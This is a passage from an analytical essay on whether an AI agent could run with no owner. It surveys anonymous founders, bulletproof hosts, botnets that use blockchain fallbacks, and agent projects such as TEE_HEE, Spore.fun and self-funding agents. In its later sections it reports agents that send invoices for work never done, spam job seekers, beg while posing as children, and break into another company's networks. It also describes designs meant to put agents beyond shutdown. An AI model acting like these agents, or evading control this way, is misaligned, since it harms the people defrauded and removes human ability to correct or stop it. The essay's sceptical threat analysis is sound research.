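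Contracts are also *deterministic*, which means that the same input always gives the same result. They have to be, or the network's thousands of computers could never agree on what happened. Before making a contract immutable, its author can read in the code everything it could do, though The DAO's investors discovered that people don't always read code well. Someone who gives up control of an agent doesn't know what it will do, because its actions depend on a model that may answer the same question differently twice and on whatever strangers write to it.

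The reasoning in *Van Loon* doesn't transfer easily to AI agents either. The court relied on the fact that nobody can exclude others from the pools or unplug them. In Willett's terms, an agent is much closer to the vending machine, because the processor that runs its model has an owner and a court can seize it like any other machine. The reasoning might still apply to an immutable contract that holds the agent's savings.

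Hu and Fangting expect that when authorities cannot shut down a program on a blockchain, they will target the services around it. Websites will delist it, issuers of digital dollars will freeze its funds, and oracles will refuse to serve it. They call this quarantine, which fairly describes what happened to Tornado Cash. The mixer survived because its essential part was a few pages of code that the network was already storing. An AI agent's essential part is a rented computer, so a launcher who wants it to last as long as Tornado Cash's pools have must find a host who will not or cannot switch it off.

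## Anonymous hosting and networks without a centre

The second premise, that the launcher can stay untraceable, often conflates three arrangements: hiding who launched a service, hiding where it runs, and running it on so many machines that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Each can exist without the others. A blogger who uses a false name and an ordinary rented server hides only their identity. Bram Cohen released BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that can work without any central server, under his own name in 2001.

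Of the three, only a hidden identity directly protects the launcher from liability. A hidden location helps indirectly, because a host the police can find may have payment records and logs that lead to the customer. Spreading a service over many machines makes it harder to stop, which matters for the fourth premise, but does little to hide who started it.

### Two founders who hid their names

An unidentified person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in 2008, started the network in January 2009, worked on it with other programmers for about two years and then stopped answering. According to *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, patterns in the public ledger suggest that Satoshi holds about 1.1 million bitcoin, the great majority of which have never moved. They would have been worth about $139 billion at the peak price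 of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026) put the fortune at $89 billion this October.

Many people have tried to identify Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Fortune (2026) lists some failed attempts, including a 2014 Newsweek cover story about a Californian named Dorian Nakamoto and a 2024 HBO documentary about a young Canadian programmer. An Australian, Craig Wright, claimed for years to be Satoshi until the High Court in London ruled in 2024 that he wasn't and that he had forged documents on a large scale. In April 2026 the New York Times reporter John Carreyrou named the British computer scientist Adam Back as Satoshi. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) was not persuaded either way, writing in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* that the article is convincing, "but it's written to be convincing". Comparisons of writing style haven't settled the matter. Huxiu notes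 that different studies point to different people, and that Wright has ranked near the top.

Satoshi's silence since 2011 has probably done as much to protect Satoshi's anonymity as any technical precaution. Spending the coins would require signing a transaction that everyone could see, and converting them to dollars would probably require using an exchange that asks for a name. But as far as anyone knows, the people looking for Satoshi have mostly been journalists and enthusiasts, who can't order an email company to hand over its records, and inventing Bitcoin was not a crime. Someone whose agent empties pension accounts would face investigators with much greater powers, so Satoshi's seventeen years of anonymity are weaker evidence than they seem that such a person could stay hidden.

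Ross Ulbricht did face those investigators. In 2009 he wrote in an email that he wanted an online shop "that couldn't be traced back to" him, and in 2011 he opened Silk Road, a marketplace mainly for illegal drugs. It ran on Tor, a network that passes internet traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers under layers of encryption, so that none of them can see both ends of a connection. Tor can hide a website's location as well as its visitors'. Customers paid in bitcoin. Lynch (2017) reports in *United States of America v. Ulbricht*, the appeal court's opinion, that prosecutors put drug sales at about $183 million over less than three years, and that Ulbricht earned millions in commissions. He ran the site as "Dread Pirate Roberts", after a fictional pirate whose name passes from one man to the next.

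Sophos (2015), retelling a New York Times report, credits a tax investigator named Gary Alford with finding Ulbricht through Google searches. According to an account quoted in Schneier (2013), *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security*, someone called "altoid" posted some of the first advertisements for Silk Road on two internet forums. About nine months later, altoid posted again, looking for an IT specialist to join a bitcoin start-up, and gave an email address that contained Ulbricht's full name. A founder who had walked away after the first advertisements would have had no reason to hire anyone.

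The rest of the evidence also came from the fact that he was still running the site:

- Agents persuaded low-level administrators to cooperate, took over their accounts and chatted with Dread Pirate Roberts as his own staff.
- Court orders let them record which internet addresses Ulbricht's home router was in contact with, though not what was said. This helped them match his time online with the pirate's.
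- On 1 October 2013 they followed him into a public library in San Francisco. An agent posing as a member of staff asked Dread Pirate Roberts to look at some flagged messages, which made him log in, and others then arrested Ulbricht with the conversation open on his screen.
- His laptop contained a journal, thousands of pages of chat logs, accounts of the site's profits and the private key that signed the pirate's posts. The matching public key had never changed, which undermined any suggestion that the name had passed to somebody else.
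- The laptop also held about $18 million in bitcoin. From the public ledger, investigators worked out that some 89 percent of it had come from Silk Road's servers in Iceland.

The investigators did all this without breaking Tor's encryption, even though the investigation was not especially well run. One of the two teams spent time on two innocent men, and two of its agents stole from the site and went to prison for it. The ledger remained useful long afterwards. In a court filing, the US Department of Justice (2022) claimed another 51,351 bitcoin that it had traced to a theft from Silk Road ten years earlier. Ulbricht received a life sentence in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

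### Hosts that promise to ignore the police

Ordinary hosting companies drop customers who attract complaints, partly because their own suppliers might otherwise drop them. A bulletproof host tolerates the complaints for a fee. It still depends on suppliers for machines, internet addresses and connections, but it often deals with them through shell companies, so that complaints reach a firm with no staff or assets.

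Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised on criminal forums that it "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). In March 2026 it offered an "additional protection plan", under which it would move a customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on if the police sent an official request about that customer. Virtualine told customers that it did not accept child abuse material or terrorism, but the department says it kept hosting a site that sold sexual images of minors after warnings from police in three countries.

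This protects the customer's server much better than the customer's identity. Virtualine took payment in cryptocurrency, and the research firm TRM Labs could trace the payments. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports TRM's breakdown of what the host received directly from customers and other known parties this year. Nearly 44 percent came from a Russian drug market, nearly 17 percent from a sextortion scheme and almost 13 percent from a cryptocurrency mixer, with smaller shares from ransomware gangs and others. These labels give an investigator somewhere to start, though they don't name individuals. If police seize the machines, they may also get whatever the customers left on them.

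### What takedowns have achieved

The best-measured takedown took place on 11 November 2008, when the companies that connected McColo, a Californian host, to the internet cut it off. They acted on evidence of what its customers were doing, without a court order. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), the controllers of six major botnets went offline at once. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75 percent of the world's spam to the botnets that McColo hosted.

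Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, measured about 60 percent and suggested that the lowest estimates came from people who counted only the spam that got past their filters. The public therefore benefited less than the raw figure implies. At one British internet provider, the spam that blacklists already caught fell by a larger percentage than the total.

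The hijacked computers were still infected and ready to receive commands. When another company briefly reconnected McColo, they resumed spamming within hours. Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, also had a fallback. Bots that lost contact generated a list of new domain names to try, and the operators only had to register one of them. The Conficker worm soon took this method much further. The security company FireEye registered Srizbi's domain names first, but it gave up after about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators regained control. Spam was back to 80 percent of its old level by late December (Hines, 2008, *Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo*) and had recovered completely by the second half of March, four months after McColo was cut off.

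German police instead went after the people who ran CyberBunker, a hosting service in a former NATO bunker that accepted almost any customer, including the drug market Wall Street Market. SecurityWeek's *Germany Jails Operators of ‘Cyberbunker’ Darknet Hub* reports that a court in Trier sentenced eight people in December 2021, the main defendant to five years and nine months. The judges convicted them of forming a criminal organisation but not of assisting in their customers' individual crimes. Germany's highest criminal court largely upheld the verdicts in September 2023. crypto.news' *Cyberbunker leaders face prison as appeal falls flat* describes the case as new legal ground, because nobody had proved that the hosts were involved in the illegal sites. A bunker is also a poor place to hide, because it has a physical address and an electricity bill.

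Since the start of 2025, governments have moved against these companies every few months, with mixed results:

| Date | Host | Action | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Zservers | US, UK and Australian sanctions; Dutch police take 127 servers offline | No arrests at the time |
| May 2025 | Stark Industries | EU sanctions | Related companies took over its infrastructure |
| July and November 2025 | Aeza | US sanctions, then UK sanctions and action against its British front company, Hypercore | It had used the front company after the first round |
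| November 2025 | A host the police did not name | Dutch police seize about 250 physical servers | Customers could look for another host |
| November 2025 and July 2026 | Media Land | Sanctions, then charges against three Russians over losses of more than $62 million | The defendants are in St Petersburg |
| May 2026 | Successors to Stark Industries | Dutch arrests of two owners; more than 800 servers seized | The network reportedly carried on |
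| October 2026 | Virtualine | US seizure of its main domain | The servers may still be running |

Stark Industries shows why a sanction alone may do little. KrebsOnSecurity reported in September 2025 that two related hosting companies had taken over its infrastructure, but Dutch investigators did not arrest their co-owners until the following May. The security vendor Aviatrix, summarising press coverage, said the network's scanning and botnet-building continued largely unaffected after the arrests because it had kept its core block of internet addresses. Arrests also depend on where the owners live. The US Department of Justice spent seven years investigating Media Land and has charged people whom Russia is unlikely to hand over.

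Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months. The drop is encouraging, and police action may have contributed, but it only returned the count to its early 2024 level. The count could also miss botnets that take their orders from a blockchain, since they may have no control server.

A bulletproof host can keep an ownerless agent running for months or years. But the host has its own owners, suppliers and bank balance, so the agent depends on a group of criminals who may already be under investigation.

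### Napster and BitTorrent

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs never passed through the company's machines, but users relied on its servers to find out who had a song. Record companies sued. In February 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Napster was probably liable, partly because it could search its own index and block users who broke the law. A judge ordered it to keep the record companies' songs out. Napster couldn't do so reliably, went offline in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Tens of millions of people had the software, which became useless when the company turned off its servers.

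BitTorrent spreads both files and the job of finding them among its users. A user starts with a small descriptor that contains a fingerprint for each piece of the file. The software fetches pieces from many strangers at once, checks them against the fingerprints, and passes them on to others while it is still downloading. At first a server called a *tracker* kept the list of who had which file. In 2005 programmers added a way to split that list among users' computers, so courts could no longer shut down BitTorrent by closing a server.

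Courts could still punish people who helped others use BitTorrent for piracy. In 2009, a Swedish court sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay, a website that listed BitTorrent descriptors, to a year in prison each. An appeal court shortened three of the sentences and raised the damages, but the site outlasted their prison terms. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that two companies whose file-sharing software had no Napster-style index could still be liable because they had encouraged people to infringe copyright. No court has held Cohen, BitTorrent's inventor, responsible for piracy. His identity was public, but he was protected because he hadn't promoted it.

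A network without a centre can expose its users. To swap pieces of a file, BitTorrent users have to see one another's internet addresses, and an investigator can join and record them. Syfert's *United States v. Ulbricht*, a list of cases that cite the Silk Road appeal, includes a 2025 dispute in Vermont over a federal agent who used special BitTorrent software to get a suspect's address.

BitTorrent's users keep the network running because they want the files, and doing so costs them almost nothing. An AI agent would probably have to pay people to run its model.

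### Glupteba and the blockchain as a fallback

A botnet's weak point has traditionally been the server that sends it commands. Glupteba, a botnet of hijacked Windows computers, used Bitcoin's ledger to direct its bots to a new server if their usual ones didn't respond. Each bot looked up the latest transaction from certain bitcoin addresses and decrypted a short message in it that contained the new server's domain name. Bitcoin lets people attach up to 80 bytes of any data to a payment, which is enough for a domain name. Nobody can delete the message, and posting a false one requires the private key to the address.

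Google moved against Glupteba in December 2021. According to Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, the company had removed about 63 million Google Docs that spread the malware over the preceding year, along with 1,183 accounts and 908 cloud projects. With Cloudflare and other companies, it then took down control servers and put warning pages in front of the malicious domains. It also sued two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov. Google had traced the operators through a web address left in some copies of the malware and the side businesses it led to, none of which the ledger had hidden. Those businesses sold access to stolen accounts, rented out victims' internet connections and sold credit card numbers.

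Google warned from the start that the operators would probably use the fallback to recover, and they did. The Bitcoin ledger's permanent record protected the botnet, but it also let the security firm Nozomi Networks reconstruct Glupteba's history by searching the whole ledger for its messages. SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google’s Disruption Efforts* reports that the campaign under way at the time of the takedown stopped after about two months. A larger one began in June 2022. It used more than a dozen bitcoin addresses, up from one or two in earlier campaigns, and hid more of its control servers behind Tor.

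Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78 percent by November 2022, although the operators had become active again on other companies' platforms and on internet-connected devices. The figure is Google's measure of its own success, and the post doesn't separate the effect of the takedown from that of the lawsuit. Still, a botnet that loses three-quarters of its machines is a much smaller business, even if no one can take down its noticeboard.

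The lawsuit showed that the defendants were still in control. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), they told Google that they could help take the botnet offline, then said that their employer had fired them and they no longer had access. In September 2022 their lawyer offered the private keys to the bitcoin addresses for $1 million per defendant, $110,000 in legal fees and a promise not to report them to the police. Google called the offer extortion and reported it. The judge ruled against the defendants and ordered them and their lawyer to pay Google's legal fees, but the defendants were believed to be in Russia, and a civil judgment could not send them to prison.

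Newer malware puts more of the system on a blockchain. Aeternum, which researchers at Qrator Labs found for sale on criminal forums, keeps its commands in smart contracts on the Polygon blockchain. It still depends on ordinary web infrastructure, because the commands point the bots to files at ordinary web addresses and the bots read the blockchain through public gateways, whose operators could block them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Aeternum Botnet Shifts Command Control to Polygon Blockchain* therefore overstates when it says that the design appears to remove the weak point of servers and domains "entirely". Qrator also notes, in a report by The Hacker News (2026), that the holder of the wallet can change a command. So Aeternum has an owner who can stop it, and anyone who finds that person can demand that they do so.

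### Which ties gave people away

Nobody has found Satoshi. The people behind the other cases either gave themselves away through a tie they had kept or never hid who they were.

| Case | Ties the founders or operators kept | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | None visible, apart from a claim to unspent coins | Never identified |
| Silk Road | Ownership, control and benefit | Ulbricht convicted, later pardoned |
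| CyberBunker | All four | Eight convicted |
| Napster | All four | Company closed |
| BitTorrent | Traceability, and some benefit through a company Cohen founded | No liability for users' piracy |
| Glupteba | Ownership, control and benefit | Two named and penalised, no known arrests |

Benefit and control come up together because both create new evidence every day. Ulbricht had to log in, pay staff and collect commissions for more than two years, and a single mistake in that time could expose him. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its pools but never hid their names, so prosecutors didn't need to trace them.

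However, the table can't show that giving up control and benefit keeps a launcher safe, because it includes mainly people who were caught. If ninety of a hundred anonymous launchers kept taking money, ten walked away, and the police caught a third of each group, about thirty of the thirty-three people caught would have been taking money. That would look like a strong pattern even though walking away made no difference to anyone's chance of being caught. Measuring the difference would require knowing how many launchers of each kind got away, and there is no such count because they don't report themselves.

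Some people have profited and escaped. In March 2015 the two administrators of Evolution, a drug market that grew after Silk Road closed, disappeared with about $12 million of their users' bitcoin, and no police force has announced that it caught them. The record is also skewed in the other direction. Satoshi is famous because Bitcoin succeeded, but nobody would have tried to identify someone who anonymously released a program that failed.

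The better evidence is how investigators made the link in each case. Ulbricht's chats with his staff, his logins and his commissions would not have existed if he had left in 2011. A launcher who releases an agent, never contacts it again and takes nothing from it would avoid leaving that kind of evidence, but the launch itself would still leave some. Somebody wrote or adapted the code, tested it, rented the first machine and put the first money in the agent's wallet. If that money moved on a public ledger, the payment will still be recorded there in twenty years. Alford needed patience to find one careless post among millions. AI agents can now do that sort of searching for long periods, so a trace that was safe to leave in 2011 may now be found.

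## Agents already built to run without a human in control

People were designing machines with no owner years before programs could hold a fluent conversation. In a 2013 talk in Edinburgh, Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, described a driverless taxi that belongs to nobody. The taxi earns bitcoin from its passengers and spends it on fuel, repairs and parking. If business is good, it orders another car, which repays its cost from its own fares. During slow periods it parks somewhere cheap and waits. Hearn thought such taxis could undercut ordinary ones because no owner would take a profit. Gregory Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer, proposed a more modest program called StorJ, which would sell file storage, use the proceeds to rent its own server, and copy itself to a second server once it could afford one.

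Vitalik Buterin defined terms for such systems in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, a guide he published in May 2014 while he was still building Ethereum. He described a decentralized autonomous organization as one run by software that hires people for the jobs it can't do. An autonomous agent, in his definition, needs no particular person, and no one has to know that it exists. He cited computer viruses as an example that was already common, and suggested a cloud service much like Maxwell's as a more useful one. He noted that a simple version of this service could rent servers only from the few companies its author had programmed it to deal with, while a more versatile one could work out how to use any hosting company's website, an ability that language models have since largely provided.

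In 2016 Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire, of the Berlin University of the Arts, applied the idea to a forest in a project called terra0. A smart contract would use aerial pictures to work out how many trees the forest could spare, then sell licences to cut them. The forest would use the income to buy itself from the people who had paid for the land, and later perhaps to buy more. But German land registers list only people and organizations as owners, so the forest could have owned itself only on the blockchain.

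Others have written and run working code. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, describe a contract that copies itself and is meant to live for itself, "not as a tool for humans". They tested it in 2022 on Rinkeby, a practice version of Ethereum whose coins were worthless and which its operators closed the following year. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a system close to Maxwell's plan. A human starts one file-sharing server, which then buys more servers and passes its economic settings on to them. The researchers tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market before releasing it on the real ones.

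### TEE_HEE

The whole purpose of TEE_HEE, a chatbot with its own X account and Ethereum wallet, was to convince the public that no human was secretly in charge, which none of the projects above had to do. Programmers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a research group known for its work on Ethereum, released it in 2024. In its post about the project, Nous Research calls the difficulty of convincing people the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine that had a man hidden inside.

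People who run a chatbot usually know its passwords and can write its posts themselves, but TEE_HEE's makers set it up so that they would not know its passwords. Keeping the private key to its wallet from them was simple because the program ran in a TEE, a sealed part of a processor, and created the key there. The account on X was harder because a human had to open it and so knew the first password, and because X, like most companies, lets people back in when they lose a password. The sealed program replaced that password, and the one for the email address behind the account, with passwords of its own, then removed the ways a previous owner could recover the account.

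Immediately afterwards, the chip produced an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone who compared it with the published code could conclude that only the program could now log in. Checking this was inconvenient because the post has "TODO" in three places where it should give the location of the evidence, although it links to the attestation's measurement at the end.

The makers left several limits on TEE_HEE's independence and disclosed them. Its accounts, memory and main loop were inside the sealed area, but its language model wasn't. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a company that passes them on to various models, and the makers said they were relying on OpenRouter to do so faithfully. After seven days the program would reveal its passwords to a human administrator, who could recover the account or hand it to another AI. Because everything ran on one machine, the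 makers could also "simply pull the power plug".

Control of an agent usually includes both the power to steer it and the power to stop it. For a week, the makers of TEE_HEE could not steer it, and could prove that they couldn't, but they could have stopped it immediately. Someone who wants to launch an ownerless agent has to give up the power to stop it as well.

The experiment was designed to be short. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes its guarantee as holding "during the run", and from the eighth day nobody could rule out a human author. The account's later history is poorly documented. Within months, another team was using the technique to run a family of agents.

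### Truth Terminal

The makers of TEE_HEE particularly had in mind Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey released on X in June 2024 as performance art. Its absurd and provocative posts drew a large following, and after it asked for money, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Late that year GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency associated with it, reached a value of about $1 billion. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, but *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) gives the usual account, that the chatbot's fans issued it.

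Sources also disagree about how much else Truth Terminal did alone. Hu and colleagues say it independently managed its account and its wallet. Nous Research says a human copied out its words and posted them by hand, and that Ayrey held both the password and the private key. Nous Research had a rival design to promote, but its version is more specific, and Ayrey's own plans support it. Hu and colleagues report that he considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide it. He could have transferred those assets to a trust only if he already controlled them.

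Because Ayrey had to post every one of Truth Terminal's messages, he could block any of them by doing nothing. He may have passed on everything faithfully, as Nous Research allows, but an outside observer could not tell whether he had no say or simply approved of everything the agent did. He joked that it was like a teenage boy who blows up letterboxes when he is bored. The best reading of the evidence is that Truth Terminal had an owner who gave it unusual freedom and was slightly alarmed by the result.

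### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out sealed computing, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Its rules allowed only AI agents to create new agents, and each agent had to cover its own costs or stop running.

An agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose only use is speculation, and posted on X to get people to buy it. It used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce by copying the file of settings that shaped its behaviour, such as how often it posted, changing some of them at random, and starting one or more new agents with the changed settings. An agent that did not reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

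Hu and Rong followed the agents' posts from January to April 2025, traced their coins on the public ledger and interviewed two of the developers. They count thirteen descendants of the original agent: two children (Adam and Eve), six grandchildren, four great-grandchildren and one great-great-grandchild. On 18 May 2025 only the original, which was also the only agent humans had started, was still alive. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held $114,072.

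Much of the trouble came from *snipers*, traders and bots that watch the ledger for new coins. When they saw a parent funding a launch, they bought the first coins in the same block, before ordinary buyers could, and left the new agent without a market. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out Generation 1, which must mean the first attempts at offspring, since the original agent survived.

The developers devised the defence against snipers. They first had each parent spread its money over seven trial launches and keep the one that snipers had touched least, but this annoyed legitimate buyers. They then wrote a launch in several stages that published the new coin's address only once the early trading looked natural. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much help are evolving in the wild or in a "digital terrarium".

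Sealed hardware can keep an agent's maker from steering it, but strangers without any keys could still influence these agents by writing to them. The agents stored every reply they received and used it later, so trolls who repeated an insult often enough could get an agent to repeat it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people spammed an agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it treated the token as its own.

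The developers also had a kill switch that, according to Hu and Rong, let them terminate any agent at will. The developer who mentioned Betty's token describes a more automatic version, which stops an agent after its coin has lost value for two weeks. A year later, Hu and Rong wrote in *Sovereign Agents* that the developers could not terminate a running agent, which is hard to reconcile with either version. The earlier paper is better evidence on this point because it draws on interviews with the people who had the switch.

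*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) nonetheless repeats the stronger claim, citing Spore.fun as proof that agents can already run with no human able to stop them. On that basis, Hu and Long have designed agents that would carry out a dead person's wishes for ever. Volunteers have drafted wills for these agents, and one asked for an agent to keep retouching their photographs, but Hu and Long have not activated any of the agents.

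X could also shut the agents out of its platform. It caps the number of posts an account can make, requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its programming interface, and in April 2025 banned accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent that finds its investors on X has little chance of raising money once X suspends it. Phala had a commercial interest in the experiment because the agents paid rent to its network.

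### Why people build such agents

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people. Five were developers or founders at companies that provide decentralized computing, blockchain games or social apps. The others were a developer at a group that researches blockchain risks, a manager at a financial software company and an academic. They also used recordings of eight sessions at a 2025 conference on agents and Ethereum, where Buterin spoke. One interviewee had worked on Spore.fun, so the evidence in this study partly overlaps with that in the Spore.fun study.

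The main reason people gave was that they trust machines more than they trust one another. Buyers of a new cryptocurrency often lose their money when its founders suddenly sell their own holdings. One developer said people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can do this to them. Another said AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Some disliked the power a central operator has over a system, and some hoped agents could moderate online organizations without being open to bribes.

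Hu and colleagues don't report that any interviewee wanted to escape liability. This is only weak evidence that the motive is rare, because they found interviewees through emails and personal referrals, and someone who plans to launch an untraceable agent has little reason to discuss it with a university researcher.

Several of the builders were worried about liability. One said of an agent whose coin somebody else had launched that "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". Builders who design agents to have no owner try to exploit this link between control and responsibility. The creator of a social app said that agents there had published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. A developer at a cloud provider thought it very difficult to have a kill switch in sealed hardware unless the builder puts one there on purpose.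 The same developer said it is also difficult to prove that an agent that has been shut down will not start again somewhere else.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the builders have replaced trust in the developer with trust in the language model. Sealing an agent protects it from a dishonest developer, but it doesn't stop the model from making things up, and it removes the person who could have corrected the mistake. Most existing agents were easier to stop than this suggests. One interviewee said they would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or their access to models.

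There are also fewer such agents than there appear to be. Hu and colleagues write that people have deployed thousands, with a combined market value of $10 billion in December 2024. That figure is the value of the coins attached to the agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,900 crypto projects that call themselves AI, and a closer study of ten whose agents are supposed to invest money. Most of the agents did not trade on their own. Developers said that even on platforms with over 17,000 agent launches, the great majority were "basic API integrations", meaning little more than a chatbot connected to an outside service. The coins had fallen by an average of 93 percent from their peaks.

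### The self-funding agents of 2026

By 2026 language models could do work that people pay for, and several projects gave agents some money and left them to earn more. The developer Sigil Wen stated the aim most bluntly. His Conway project publishes the code for an agent it calls an automaton, which improves and copies itself and needs no human operator. His introduction to the code includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing".

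An automaton buys its computing from Conway Cloud, which runs on servers that Wen buys, and relies on language models that other companies run. Its creator also keeps the right to audit it. An explanation in the news feed of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, compares the public code to a robot's body and Conway's private services to the robot's charging station, bank account and phone line. Anyone can copy the code, but Conway decides whether the services keep running. There seem to be no public figures on how much the automatons have earned or how long they have lasted.

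Other agents have published their accounts. The best documented is sami, which a Japanese project started on 27 March 2026 with the instruction "Live freely". *$600 to Live*, by sami openlife (2026), describes the agent's terms as $600 for thirty days and then a shutdown, "possibly forever". The shutdown didn't happen. *What $15 a Day Buys You*, by samiopenlife, reports that on day 58 the agent had a budget of $15 a day, refilled at 7 a.m. Tokyo time. It had earned $50, all from one job building a bot for a client.

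Three weeks later its income was still $50. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, reports spending of $30 a day, or about $2,370 in total. That total is exactly 79 times $30, so it seems to have been calculated from the current budget rather than added up from actual bills. It also doesn't fit the $15 a day reported on day 58. If the agent spent its first $600 in thirty days, then $15 a day until day 58 and $30 a day after that, the total would be about $1,650. Even against that lower total, it had earned back only about 3 percent of its costs.

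Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a more flattering version, based on a single thread on X. In it, the project gave six agents $600 each, five ran out of money, and sami kept itself going by finding work. The part about the other five may well be true, but sami's own accounts show that somebody kept refilling its budget.

The other published results are of a similar size:

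- *I am an autonomous AI agent* reports two sales in ten weeks, worth $54, from an agent that sells files for programmers.
- In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner of an agent called Earendel says that it earned enough to buy its own $750 computer. On its first day it made $3.55 from a guide to writing prompts. On the second day its owner wrote about the experiment on Reddit, where more than 200,000 people saw the post, and eight people paid for the guide, which was free.
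- Agents on iLands, a platform where they take commissions, spent September 2026 emailing strangers for work or money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes requests for $20 from agents that said they would otherwise be shut down, some of which pretended to be children. One had gone 26 days without an order.
- One iLands agent, Pip, did find a customer. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, got in touch after a philosopher at Google DeepMind had shared one of its emails with over a million people.

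Earendel and Pip both found buyers after a human made them briefly famous, and at least some of those buyers were paying for the novelty of dealing with an AI agent. That income will shrink as such agents become common. It also depends on attracting attention, which is awkward for an agent whose launcher wants to stay hidden.

Controlled tests have gone no better so far. Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours the models had no revenue and had cost nearly $3,200. About $2,800 of this was spent on running the models, which is more than the $2,100 they had started with, so the lab must have paid part of the bill. One model sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had never done. Another collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam,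 and a third model was idle for over 40 hours at a stretch.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, ran a larger trial with the strongest public models at the end of November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent very little, but it sold nothing. Few human businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours either, and the rules forbade the agents to approach strangers by email. The trial therefore shows that current agents can't quickly support themselves through honest work, but leaves open whether they could earn enough over a year or through fraud.

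### Which ties the builders cut

None of these agents was ownerless. Their makers mostly worked in public because they wanted investors, readers or credit for an idea, so these cases don't show whether someone who launches an agent can stay untraceable. They are better evidence about control. Builders who gave up any control gave up the power to steer the agent, but either they or a company they depended on could still stop it.

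| System | Legal ownership | Traceability | Control | Benefit | Who could still have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | Makers claimed it for the agent | Holds | Steering cut for seven days; stopping kept | Publicity only | Its makers, X, OpenRouter |
| Truth Terminal | Holds | Holds | Holds, through the keys and the posting | Holds | Ayrey, X |
| Spore.fun | Makers claimed it for the agents | Holds | Steering partly cut; kill switch kept | Rent and publicity for Phala | The developers, Phala's machine owners, X |
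| Conway automatons | Not disclaimed | Holds at least as far as Conway | Creator can audit; Conway supplies the computing | Holds for Conway, which sells the services | Conway, the companies that run the models |
| sami | Holds | Holds | Holds, through the daily budget | $50 and some attention | Whoever refills the budget, the company that runs its model |

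## Whether an ownerless agent could keep itself running

The fifth premise is that an agent can keep paying its running costs after its launcher gives up control of it. In June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research consortium that links several universities, released a survey that treats something close to this as a coming danger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may also have cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Someone might release one on purpose, or a company's agent might escape its test environment and copy itself. The survey discusses the abilities such an agent would need and the harm it could do, but it leaves open how anyone would detect and stop the agent and doesn't work out what it would cost to run.

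To keep running without an owner, an agent needs a model, computing power, income, accounts with companies that check identity, and repair when something breaks. An agent can act without permission and still meet none of these needs itself. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's networks this year ran entirely on OpenAI's machines and at its expense, and Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that they made no attempt to find other computing power. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) blames flaws in the laboratories' security practices and in regulation. That focus seems right, because the incident is evidence about how well agents are contained and offers hardly any evidence about whether they can support themselves.

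### A model

An agent can rent a model from a company or run its own copy of one with open weights.

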